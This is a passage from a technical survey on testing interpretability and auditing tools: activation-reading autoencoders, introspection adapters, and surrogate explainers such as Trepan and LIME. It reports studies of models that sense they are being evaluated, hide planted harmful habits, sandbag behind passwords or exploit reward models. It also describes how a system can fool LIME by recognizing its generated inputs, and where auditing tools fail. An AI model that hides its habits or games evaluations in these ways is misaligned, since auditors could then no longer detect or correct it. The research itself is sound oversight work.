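The autoencoder has also picked up signs that a model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled descriptions at 50 tokens of each reply and counted the reply if any of them mentioned an evaluation. The share of replies counted exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% in ordinary coding sessions. Opus 4.6 never voiced a suspicion on seven of those 10 evaluations. A reader of the transcripts might also recognize many of the evaluations, so steering provides better evidence. When the researchers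 pushed the activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, the rate rose or fell accordingly, even on evaluations where the model voiced no suspicion. The rate is useful for comparing conditions, but it doesn't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. On a test involving blackmail, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly stated its suspicion.

### Predicting what an edit will do

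An explanation of why a model did something should help predict what it would do if the supposed cause were absent. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to test whether explanations do this (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026). Three of the four researchers had worked on natural language autoencoders.

CHIVE samples 30 replies to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour in the replies, then edits the prompt in various ways and samples again. In one short program, for example, a function named randomNum(max, min) returned numbers from 2 to 11 when given 10 and 2, but Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 replies. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had caused the error.

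Karvonen and colleagues turned each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15, and they discarded results in between. A second AI model, the predictor, read the transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five queries to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. It could not alter the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment. The table gives the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

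| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor, and Gemini did much worse with two of them. The tools did not help with claims about Qwen3-8B either. More tool calls, more token positions and an overnight search for better instructions made no difference.

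The tools did change the predictor's answers, sometimes for the better. Gemma had explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization, and the autoencoder's descriptions repeated that idea at every token without mentioning the surrounding context. The predictor correctly inferred that Gemma would give the same explanation if the context were removed. In another case, Gemma filled in the name of a streaming channel, "xqc", by copying a default value from an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which led the predictor to a wrong answer it had avoided when it saw only the transcript.

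Karvonen and colleagues examined the autoencoder's descriptions to see why it did not help overall. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but not the connection between them. They stated the cause for only three of the 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. Access to the autoencoder also made Opus 4.8 more likely to predict no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

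Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they used descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and changes to the method did not help. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions.

A common defence of these tools is that they suggest ideas for researchers to test. Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which an autoencoder had suggested a cause, including the replies in Russian, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, asking for five possible causes. For each model and case, the previously reported cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, the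 autoencoder's contribution in these cases may have been to support one idea over others, which is the skill CHIVE tests.

Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons not to dismiss the tools. CHIVE covers only behaviour whose cause a clean edit can isolate, and in those cases an investigator can run the edit instead. Auditors need the tools most when no such edit exists. In their own summary of the work, the researchers add that most of the behaviour was simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly. Auditors also often want to know what a model believed, and a verbalizer could get that right even if it failed to predict the effect of an edit.

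They don't think this justifies causal claims. If an auditor reports that a model thought bypassing a permission was legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought otherwise. They treat such claims from activation-reading tools as "suggestive evidence" and recommend that published case studies separate what the transcript already showed from what only the tool revealed.

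## Testing adapters that make a model describe itself

Unlike a verbalizer, an introspection adapter changes the model it reports on. If a model with the adapter on writes that it flatters users, an auditor usually wants to know whether it also flatters them with the adapter off.

A self-report can be accurate without being grounded. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) defines a report as accurate (the paper's word is "faithful") if it matches what the model does, and as grounded if the process that produces the behaviour also produces the report. Suppose a model always picks the cheapest builder and reports that it does. If an internal preference for low prices produces both the choice and the report, weakening that preference should change both. If the model has only learned that people often give this answer, the report will stay the same when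 the choices change.

Accurate reports are enough for an auditor who only wants ideas to test, even if the reports are ungrounded. Grounding matters more when nobody can observe the behaviour, for instance when it appears only after a rare trigger, because an ungrounded report could then become false without anyone noticing.

### Training on planted habits

Shenoy and colleagues planted habits from eight categories in 682 versions of their starting model. Some versions mention tidal pools in every context, and others answer maths questions correctly only after a password. For most categories, they instructed a model to show the habit, discarded answers that didn't show it, and trained a small adapter Δᵢ on the rest. They also removed some easy clues. For example, when the habit was a rule such as always buying the cheapest house, they had a language model rewrite the training answers to follow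 the rule without stating it.

They then trained the shared introspection adapter, A. At each step they attached A to several versions, asked each a general question about unusual behaviour, and adjusted A to reduce

loss = −log p(correct description | question), with weights W + Δᵢ + A

Only A changes during this stage. The same question has a different correct answer for each version, so A can do well only if the model's answer depends on Δᵢ.

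An adapter trained this way can still report a plausible habit that a version of the model doesn't have, if the adapter wasn't trained on that version. To discourage this, Shenoy and colleagues held out a tenth of the habits and sampled reports from the versions with those habits. A language model scored each report from 1 to 10. The researchers paired reports that scored at least 7 with reports that scored at least two points lower, and also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated habits. They finished training the adapter on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

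This stage raised the rate of correct reports on every group of models tested. Shenoy and colleagues think it works by suppressing inventions. But their usual measure counts only correct reports, so it can't show directly whether inventions became rarer.

### What the reports got right and wrong

With the adapter, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly described habits left out of the training set 77.3% of the time. A 0.6-billion-parameter version did so 37.7% of the time, and without the adapter every size scored below 10%. The harder tests used models that other researchers had designed or that had learned their habits in other ways.

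| Models tested | What the reports got right | What they missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 56 AuditBench models, trained to hide a harmful habit | At least one correct description for 50 models | Nothing correct for the other six |
| Nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher | The habit was among five guesses in 57.8% of runs | No mention of the cipher |
| One model with 52 habits that exploit a reward model | 16 habits, compared with two without the adapter | No mention of the aim behind them, a high reward-model score |
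| Two models that underperform on purpose | 33.0% of responses mentioned underperformance | The wrong subjects, and passwords the models did not use |

On AuditBench, an AI agent with ten guesses found the hidden habit 59% of the time when it could use the adapter. It found the habit 53% of the time with the next-best tool and 44% of the time with an activation oracle.

A report can mix real evidence with material from the training set, as the results for the underperforming models show. The adapter's training had included models that underperform on one subject unless the user gives a password, and its reports on the new models mostly followed that pattern. It gave the same kind of report 15.8% of the time for AuditBench models, which do not underperform on purpose, compared with 33.0% for the underperforming models. The difference suggests that the adapter detected something but filled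 in the details from its training set. Shenoy and colleagues add that the underperforming models might share some unrelated feature with the training set, and note that they had no harmless models of this size for comparison.

The choice of training set also affects how often the adapter finds a real habit. When the researchers included models that play harmless roles in it, correct reports about the same group of AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples biased the adapter toward harmless answers.

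Most of these tests cover habits that someone added to the starting model. To test habits already in it, the researchers took two AuditBench models as new starting points and trained an introspection adapter on versions of each, without rewarding it for reporting the AuditBench habit. The adapters reported those habits in 8% and 10% of responses. When the same habits were added after the adapter's training, the rates were 22% and 26%. Neither model had ever disclosed its habit when questioned directly, so even 8% is an improvement. But with rates this low, the lack of a report is weak evidence that a starting model has no such habit.

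### Adapters that work in only one setting

Shenoy and colleagues built on Diff Interpretation Tuning, the method in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Goel and colleagues made 4,760 versions of a model, each of which brings up one topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt begins with a secret code. They trained an adapter on 4,660 of these versions to name the topic, then tested it on the other 100. In a second experiment, they trained each version on 100 news stories written around one headline, and another adapter had to produce the headline.

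A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| | Models with a hidden topic | Models trained on news |
|---|---|---|
| Topic adapter | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| News adapter | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Same question, no adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter was nearly useless on the other kind of model, even though Goel and colleagues converted its answers into the right format before scoring them. The topic adapter did work with a new kind of trigger, scoring 4.66 when an invisible character replaced the code. It had learned to find topics whatever the trigger, but not to describe fine-tuning in general. Shenoy and colleagues trained on more varied habits and larger models, and their adapters transferred much better. But on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, training on five categories of habit instead of one raised correct reports on AuditBench only from 1.9% to 10.0%,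 and further categories did not help.

Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic. The adapters failed on all 100 test versions of each of five models. Checking a code may be much easier than producing it, just as software can check a password without storing it in readable form. A self-report may therefore name a dangerous behaviour correctly without giving any useful information about when it occurs.

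The topic adapter's success is good evidence against substitution from the training labels, because each test version had its own topic. It is less clear whether the adapter's reports are grounded. It might identify the topic from the trace that narrow fine-tuning leaves in the activations, without using the computation that recognizes the code and brings up basketball. Goel and colleagues also warn of disturbance. The answering model has no access to its state before fine-tuning, and their adapter could interfere with the weight change it is meant to describe.

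### Looking for a shared cause

Atkinson and colleagues tested grounding more directly, in a restricted setting, by checking whether a model's own reports about a learned behaviour draw on the same parts of the model as the behaviour itself. Their adapter teaches the model the behaviour, and nothing in its training rewards self-description, so the experiment doesn't test an introspection adapter.

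They invented 100 characters who choose between products by five features. Gregor Samsa, for example, chooses between washing machines by noise, price and three other features. Each feature has a random importance from −100 to 100, and the character prefers the product with the higher total:

total = Σ importance × feature value, with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1

Suppose only price and capacity mattered, with importances of −100 and 50. A machine with a price of 0.2 and a capacity of 0.4 scores −20 + 20 = 0. One with a price of 0.6 and a capacity of 0.8 scores −60 + 40 = −20, so the character chooses the cheaper machine.

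The training data contained only such choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the five importance values. They then estimated the values implied by its choices and compared the sets by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Because the values were random, the model could not work them out from common sense.

The researchers compared an early and a later copy of Qwen3-32B, saved during the same training run. The values implied by the model's choices correlated 0.82 with the intended values in the early copy and 0.92 in the later one. The correlation between the implied values and the model's stated values rose from 0.25 to 0.83. The two copies make similar choices, but the later one describes them much more accurately. The smaller Qwen models also learned the choices but never described them accurately.

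To see what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from successive layers. The later copy responded to the removals five or six layers earlier, out of 64, than the early copy did, which suggests that training had moved the preferences to earlier layers. The researchers then forced the preferences into early layers of Qwen3-14B, whose self-reports had been poor, by training adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. The self-reports became markedly more accurate than when all the layers were trained. To control for the smaller number of trainable weights, they trained only later layers instead, and the reports had a correlation of about zero or below. The researchers speculate that preferences must be available early enough for the model's existing machinery for putting things into words to use them.

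They next tested for grounding without reading the reports, using a measure they call attribution similarity. While gradually switching an adapter on, they estimated how much each part of it contributed to the change in the model's output, once for choices and once for self-reports. They took the cosine similarity of the two lists of contributions. If three parts contribute 3, 1 and 0 to the choices and 3, 0 and 1 to the reports, the similarity is 9/10 = 0.9. If the contributions to the reports are 0, 1 and 3 instead, it is 1/10 = 0.1.

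Atkinson and colleagues measured this in 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one started from the early copy and the other from the later one. Average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. Reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

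These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also checked them by intervention. They ranked an adapter's matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than inaccurate ones to recover a given share of the effect.

This supports a shared cause, but the 32 pairs are less independent than they look. Every accurate model started from one saved copy and every inaccurate model from another, so any other difference between the two copies could contribute to the gap. A comparison of 100 characters within the early copy avoids this problem, but it found a correlation between similarity and accuracy of only 0.197, with an interval that barely excludes zero. The similarity scores of the two groups also overlap, so the method can't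 reliably classify a single model. An accurate Gemma-4-31B model, from another model family, showed the same shift towards early layers, but the full similarity test covers only Qwen and these simple numerical preferences.

### Reports that follow a changing model

When a model is trained to explain itself, the correct explanations come from the model as it was before training, but training changes its behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked whether the trained model's explanations describe the old behaviour or the new.

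They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. The labels came from the original model's answers with and without the hint. To limit changes in behaviour, they minimized

(error in the explanations) + λ · KL(original, trained)

Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it, but the trained model answers B both times. The training label, that removing the hint changes the answer, is then false for the trained model. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanations favoured its new behaviour 79% of the time, which Guo and colleagues call introspective coupling. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals.

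When they removed the KL penalty, the result reversed, and explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. They propose that coupling requires the labels to agree well enough with the model's current behaviour throughout training. To test this, they kept generating new labels and randomly made a chosen share of them wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were right, but at 60% the explanations fitted neither the old behaviour nor the new.

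The 70% threshold probably isn't general, because coupling also survived when all the labels came from a Llama model whose explanations matched the original Qwen's in only 53% of cases. The results may differ because Llama's disagreements weaken the coupling less than random errors do, or because the threshold experiment used a higher learning rate. Guo and colleagues also found that higher learning rates made the behaviour drift further but strengthened the coupling, which is evidence against their own hypothesis.

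Most of these experiments trained all the model's weights. In those that trained adapters, coupling appeared at rank 96 but not at rank 80 or below. Goel and colleagues used rank-16 adapters for their reports, and so did Shenoy and colleagues on their 14-billion-parameter model. The tasks differ, so these results don't show that the rank-16 adapters describe outdated behaviour, but we shouldn't assume that coupling will correct their reports.

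Guo and colleagues also found some evidence of grounding. They copied activations between pairs of questions at many layers and positions, and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the coupled model, 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original. The same places in the coupled model therefore affect both its answers and its explanations. The evidence was weaker for the answer the model would give without the hint, where the two effects were correlated only when activations were copied in one direction.

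In another experiment, a model learned answers to nonsense questions while it learned to explain its answers to real ones. It saw no explanations for the nonsense questions in training, but it explained 90.5% of its answers to them correctly. A second model, trained to explain only real questions, predicted the first model's behaviour on the nonsense questions no better than chance.

### Training a model to predict itself

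The hint experiments cover one narrow kind of influence. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models, the larger with 397 billion parameters, on the prompt edits from their CHIVE experiments. Each model read its own transcript and predicted whether a given edit would change its behaviour. The training data covered thousands of behaviours but included no planted hints. Both models still became substantially better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answers. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker, mixed results.

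Karvonen and colleagues treat an explanation as a claim about behaviour, not internal computation. Their training therefore rewards accuracy, which a model could improve by learning how language models in general respond to edits. Researchers can test whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself by training a different model on the same data.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares a model trained to report on itself with two other models trained on the same data. The researchers used a rank-32 adapter to train Qwen3.6-27B in a second role, an observer that answers questions about the assistant. They tested the observer on transcripts from the original model, asking, for example, whether the assistant had lied or given in to a user's opinion. Its average AUC was 0.907, while the other two models scored 0.684 and 0.647.

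The gap suggests that sharing weights with the assistant helps, but the two trained outsiders used as the control may simply have been poor monitors. They did much worse than GLM-5.3, a larger model with no training on this data, which scored 0.828 from the transcripts alone.

The observer's training also changed the assistant, even though the researchers regularly trained it back towards its original outputs. In 1,721 cases where the original had given in to the user's opinion, the changed assistant clearly gave in 43.8% of the time and clearly did not 7.8% of the time, and the rest were ambiguous. Only 70% of one kind of the observer's training labels and 34% of the other still applied to new answers from the changed assistant. Some labels describe details of a particular answer, so they might also fail on a second answer from the original. But the changed assistant's answers were also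 shorter, which suggests that its behavior did change.

The changed assistant was easier to monitor. Direct questions to it scored 0.892, compared with 0.776 for the original, and activation oracles improved from 0.796 to 0.849. The observer scored 0.899 on the changed assistant's transcripts, close to its score on the original's. A developer might welcome the better scores from direct questions and activation oracles, but an auditor of the original model would be getting them from a different model.

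### Checking a self-description

A tester should first check whether the model's report matches its behaviour with the adapter off. If the report includes a trigger, such as a request to fix spelling, the tester needs prompts with and without that trigger, and several sampled answers to each prompt.

Then the tester can move the adapter, without retraining it, to a changed copy of the model and ask the same question. The adapter's training labels should not have described this kind of change. If the report includes the new behaviour, the report depends on what changed in the model. If the report stays the same, it may be a substitution, or the adapter may not cover that kind of change, as with the topic and news adapters.

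Adding a habit makes a cleaner test than training one away, because a model that still reports a habit after that training might be accurately describing computation the training left intact. If the added habit sits in its own adapter, the tester can remove it exactly by switching that adapter off, then compare how often the model reports the habit with the adapter on and off.

A report that passes both checks is accurate and responds to changes in the model, but it could still come from a trace of the fine-tuning. To test for grounding, the experimenter has to edit the activations behind the behaviour and see whether the report changes along with the behaviour, as Guo and colleagues did with the hints.

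## Fidelity tests for distilled and surrogate explainers

Training a surrogate requires only the original model's inputs and outputs, so researchers can build one even when a company keeps the model's weights secret. Fidelity tests compare only the two models' outputs, so they can miss differences in how the models compute those outputs.

### A decision tree extracted from a network

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described Trepan, an algorithm that turns a trained neural network into a decision tree, a flow chart of simple tests that ends in a label. Trepan's tree is a global surrogate, meant to stand in for the network on every input.

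Programs that build trees directly from data run short of examples, because every test divides them and the lower branches get very few. Trepan generates more. If only patients over 60 with high blood pressure reach a branch, it creates random patients who fit that description and runs the network to label them. It considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test. To decide which branch to extend next, it calculates

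priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at a branch, and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network agree. Trepan scores each branch by multiplying reach by one minus fidelity. A branch with 40% of the inputs and 90% agreement scores 0.04, and one with 10% of the inputs and 50% agreement scores 0.05, so Trepan extends the second branch first. Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 tests.

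They compared these trees with trees that a standard program, C4.5, built from the data alone. All the figures are for test examples.

| Task | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Highest possible C4.5 fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 86.5% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 93.8% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
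| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 97.0% |

The last column follows from the accuracies. Two classifiers disagree whenever one is right and the other is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at least the difference between their accuracies. On heart disease, Trepan's tree agreed with the network more often than the C4.5 tree could have, which is good evidence that it learned something from the network. On the other three tasks, the C4.5 trees, which were built without the network, might have agreed with it just as often, but Craven and Shavlik did not report how often they did.

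### A surrogate for one prediction

A small tree can't follow a large model everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a local surrogate around a single input. To explain why a classifier called a review negative, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and records the classifier's probability for each. It then fits a linear model that gives a weight to each of a few words, minimizing

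loss = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

Here f is the original's probability for copy z, g is the surrogate's, D is the copy's distance from the review, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 0.5 has weight 0.78 and a copy at distance 2 has weight 0.018.

The method can expose serious faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanations included "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers, among its most important words. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was 57.3% accurate.

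But the explanation depends on the width σ. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) measured LIME's typical error on a wine classifier. It was 0.009 at a width of 0.1 and 0.652 at LIME's default width, which is about 2.7 for this dataset. At the default width, LIME did worse than a surrogate that always outputs 0.5, whose error could never exceed 0.5. The small error at the narrow width isn't necessarily impressive, because the original model's output may hardly change over so small a region.

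### Fidelity formulas

For labels, fidelity is the share of n inputs on which the two models agree. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, write it as

fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)]

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This ignores confidence, so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 count as the same answer.

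Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures disagreement between probabilities and makes the choice of inputs part of the definition:

D(g, f) = E[(g(X) − f(X))²], with X drawn from μ

E means the average, and μ is the evaluation distribution, which sets the weight of each input. Suppose the original gives two inputs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and the surrogate gives them 0.8 and 0.4. The squared differences are 0.01 and 0.04. If both inputs are equally common, D is 0.025, but if the first makes up 90% of the distribution, D falls to 0.013, even though neither model has changed. A fidelity score is therefore incomplete without the distribution used to compute it.

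Burger also compares the surrogate with a reference r, such as a constant answer:

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

If the two inputs are equally common, the best constant prediction is 0.55. It is off by 0.35 on each input, so its D is 0.1225. The surrogate's skill is therefore 1 − 0.025/0.1225, or about 0.80, on a scale where perfect agreement scores 1 and a surrogate no better than the constant scores 0.

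### How a surrogate can score 95% and learn nothing

Suppose a model approves 950 of 1,000 loan applications and rejects the other 50. A surrogate that approves every application agrees with the model 95% of the time. The table compares this surrogate with two others, using the same skill formula, with the share of disagreements in place of D.

| Surrogate | Approvals matched | Refusals matched | Overall fidelity | Skill against "always approve" |
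|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always approves | 950 of 950 | 0 of 50 | 95% | 0 |
| Cautious | 900 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 94% | −0.2 |
| Accurate | 940 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 98% | 0.6 |

Per-class fidelity shows that the constant surrogate has learned nothing about refusals, while the cautious surrogate has learned a good deal, although its overall fidelity is lower and its skill is negative. But the original model approves 50 of the 90 applications that the cautious surrogate refuses, so an applicant shouldn't rely on the surrogate's explanation of a refusal. No single figure covers all of this, so testers should publish the full counts.

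A baseline that always gives the same answer is also too easy to beat, because two competent models will often agree just by both being right. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a second imitator by the same procedure on a different, independently trained model. If this second imitator agrees with the original model as often as the real surrogate does, the agreement comes from general competence. The second imitator serves as a sham instrument, and one like it would have settled the doubt about Trepan's other three trees.

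### Held-out, borderline and shifted inputs

Fidelity must be measured on inputs that are new to the surrogate. Stanton and colleagues trained image classifiers to imitate groups of similar classifiers. In the set-up with light changes to the pictures, the imitators matched their targets almost perfectly on the training images but agreed with them on at most 84.5% of new images. For LIME, testers also need to check the surrogate on the input being explained. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) points out that LIME does not ensure that its surrogate classifies that input correctly.

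Besides new inputs and per-class counts, fidelity tests can use inputs near the decision boundary, where the original is almost undecided and a small error changes the label. Burger chose 50 such points in a two-dimensional problem and fitted a local surrogate around each. Averaged over the whole neighbourhood, D was 0.0536 and skill was 0.742, but close to the chosen points D was 0.1094 and skill was 0.258. Only 4.3% of the test inputs fell in this inner region, so they had little effect on the average. At the points themselves, where the original's probability was about 0.5, the surrogate was off by 0.19 on average.

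A related test checks whether two models that agree on an input still agree after a slight change to it. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) defines an "adversarial disagreement example" as an input for which such a change makes the models disagree. The number of these in a test set measures how fragile the agreement is.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) tested a linear surrogate on inputs both inside and outside the range of a network's training data. The network learned to predict Californian house prices using only the middle 80% of the data by income. The surrogate explained about 65% of the variance in the network's predictions in that middle group and 29% in the lowest tenth. It again explained about 65% in the highest tenth, although the network had become less accurate there and predicted actual prices less well than the surrogate did. The surrogate's agreement with the network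 therefore did not show that the network had become less accurate.

### When the surrogate misses what makes the network better

Eshbaugh found a larger gap with medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate explained 92% of the variance in a network's predictions, which most people would call high fidelity. The network explained 87% of the variance in the actual costs, a linear model trained directly on the costs explained 78%, and the surrogate explained only 67%. The surrogate missed whatever made the network better than a simple model, and it may also have copied some of the network's errors.

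An auditor wants to know about the network, so a faithful surrogate should reproduce its mistakes, and low accuracy isn't a fault in itself. But the surrogate is misleading for finding out why the network beats simpler models, because the answer lies in the 8% it leaves out. These are small networks on a few datasets, and the result doesn't always hold. On all four of Craven and Shavlik's tasks, Trepan's trees were more accurate than trees built from the data.

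### Fitting the surrogate again

If a second fit to the same model gives a different explanation, at least one of the two is incomplete. Burger explained 250 predictions about census records with LIME's fitting procedure, then drew new samples from the same neighbourhoods and fitted again. Average error on held-out records stayed at 0.0064, but the most important feature changed in 8% of cases. Burger also shuffled every feature separately, which breaks links such as the one between occupation and working hours. The most important feature then changed in 20% of cases, while the error barely changed.

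Two surrogates can match the original model's predictions equally well but attribute them to different features. Both sets of weights may be valid, because a curved function has several reasonable straight-line approximations. But a person told that marital status decided a prediction might have been told on another run that occupation did. Munoz and colleagues recommend refitting the surrogate on resampled data and reporting how consistently it uses each feature.

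### Targets whose workings are known

None of these checks shows that an explainer gives the model's actual reasons. Researchers can test that by applying the explainer to a model simple enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and sparse linear classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME found over 90% of those words on average. Finding the right words doesn't prove that LIME weighted or combined them correctly, and large networks are far more complicated than these classifiers.

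In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested fidelity metrics on explanations known to be correct. The metrics assess heat maps, which mark the pixels that mattered to a prediction, by altering pixels and checking whether the model's output changes as the map implies. The researchers trained decision trees on 50,000 images of simple shapes and, for each of 2,000 test images, read the correct map from the path the tree followed to its prediction. An accurate metric should have given these maps perfect scores.

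| Metric | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the metrics are too unreliable for real use. They think much of the problem comes from altering the images, because a textured picture with a black patch on it is unlike anything in the training data. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in models that classify molecules. An explanation may consist of two chemical bonds, and a model trained on whole molecules can respond unpredictably when given only those.

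The "perfect" maps are open to question, though. A tree's path shows exactly which pixels it tested, but the researchers had to choose how much importance to give each one. They used a measure from the tree's training, which may not match how much a pixel affects the output for one image. That choice may explain some of the shortfall. The experiment also provides no evidence against comparing a surrogate's answers with the original's on natural inputs, since that requires no altered images.

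*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) still lists the same four metrics in its account of fidelity. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use, so a developer can easily pick one that makes an explainer look better than it is.

### Models built to pass the test

A developer can also design the original model so that its explanations look good. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that made decisions about real people based on race alone. The system contained a second classifier that recognized the artificial inputs LIME generates, and it used an irrelevant feature to decide those. LIME's explanations then mostly cited the irrelevant feature. LIME's surrogate could match the system well on generated inputs while being badly wrong about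 every real person.

The trick works because generated inputs are easy to recognize. In Burger's census experiment, a detector of unusual records flagged 36% of the inputs from LIME's sampler and 10% of real records. An auditor can catch the trick by measuring fidelity on real records that the surrogate hasn't seen, where a surrogate based on the irrelevant feature would fail. The auditor should keep those records secret, because a developer who knew them could build a model that recognizes them too.

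### Students that disagree with their teachers

Surrogates are a special case of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Developers usually distil to get a smaller or cheaper model, so the student doesn't have to be readable. Even then, it often imitates the teacher poorly.

Stanton and colleagues tried several ways of training a student model to copy a teacher made up of five image classifiers. The best student gave the same label as the teacher on 86% of new images. Students trained to copy an unrelated teacher often agreed with this teacher nearly as much, so most of the 86% agreement can't be attributed to copying.

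The student failed to match the teacher even when it had the capacity to do so. The two had the same design, so a student with the teacher's weights would have been a perfect copy. Yet after 300 passes through the training images, the student agreed with the teacher on only 79% of them, and after 5,000 passes on 83%. Agreement reached nearly 100% when the student started from a blend of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random ones. Training therefore reached the solution only when it started nearby. A decision tree can't start near a network in this way, because it has no corresponding weights.

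The problem isn't universal. A student distilled from a small handwritten-digit network matched over 99% of that network's answers. But later work on harder tasks has not removed the gap, and in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) agreement was always below 100%. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) builds Stanton and colleagues' precaution into its definition of knowledge transfer, which requires the student to be significantly closer to the teacher than control students are.

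Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, studied language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation improved the smaller models by up to 10%. On two of six mathematics tests, students (the distilled models) with higher scores agreed less with their teachers, and on the other four, scores and agreement were not significantly related. Students also often got good results without reproducing the teacher's written reasoning. The researchers measured this by overlap in wording, so a student that took the same steps in different words would score lower. Written steps may also not match internal ones, and comparing internal steps requires a surrogate with parts that correspond to the original's, such as a transcoder.

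### Whether to use surrogates for high-stakes decisions

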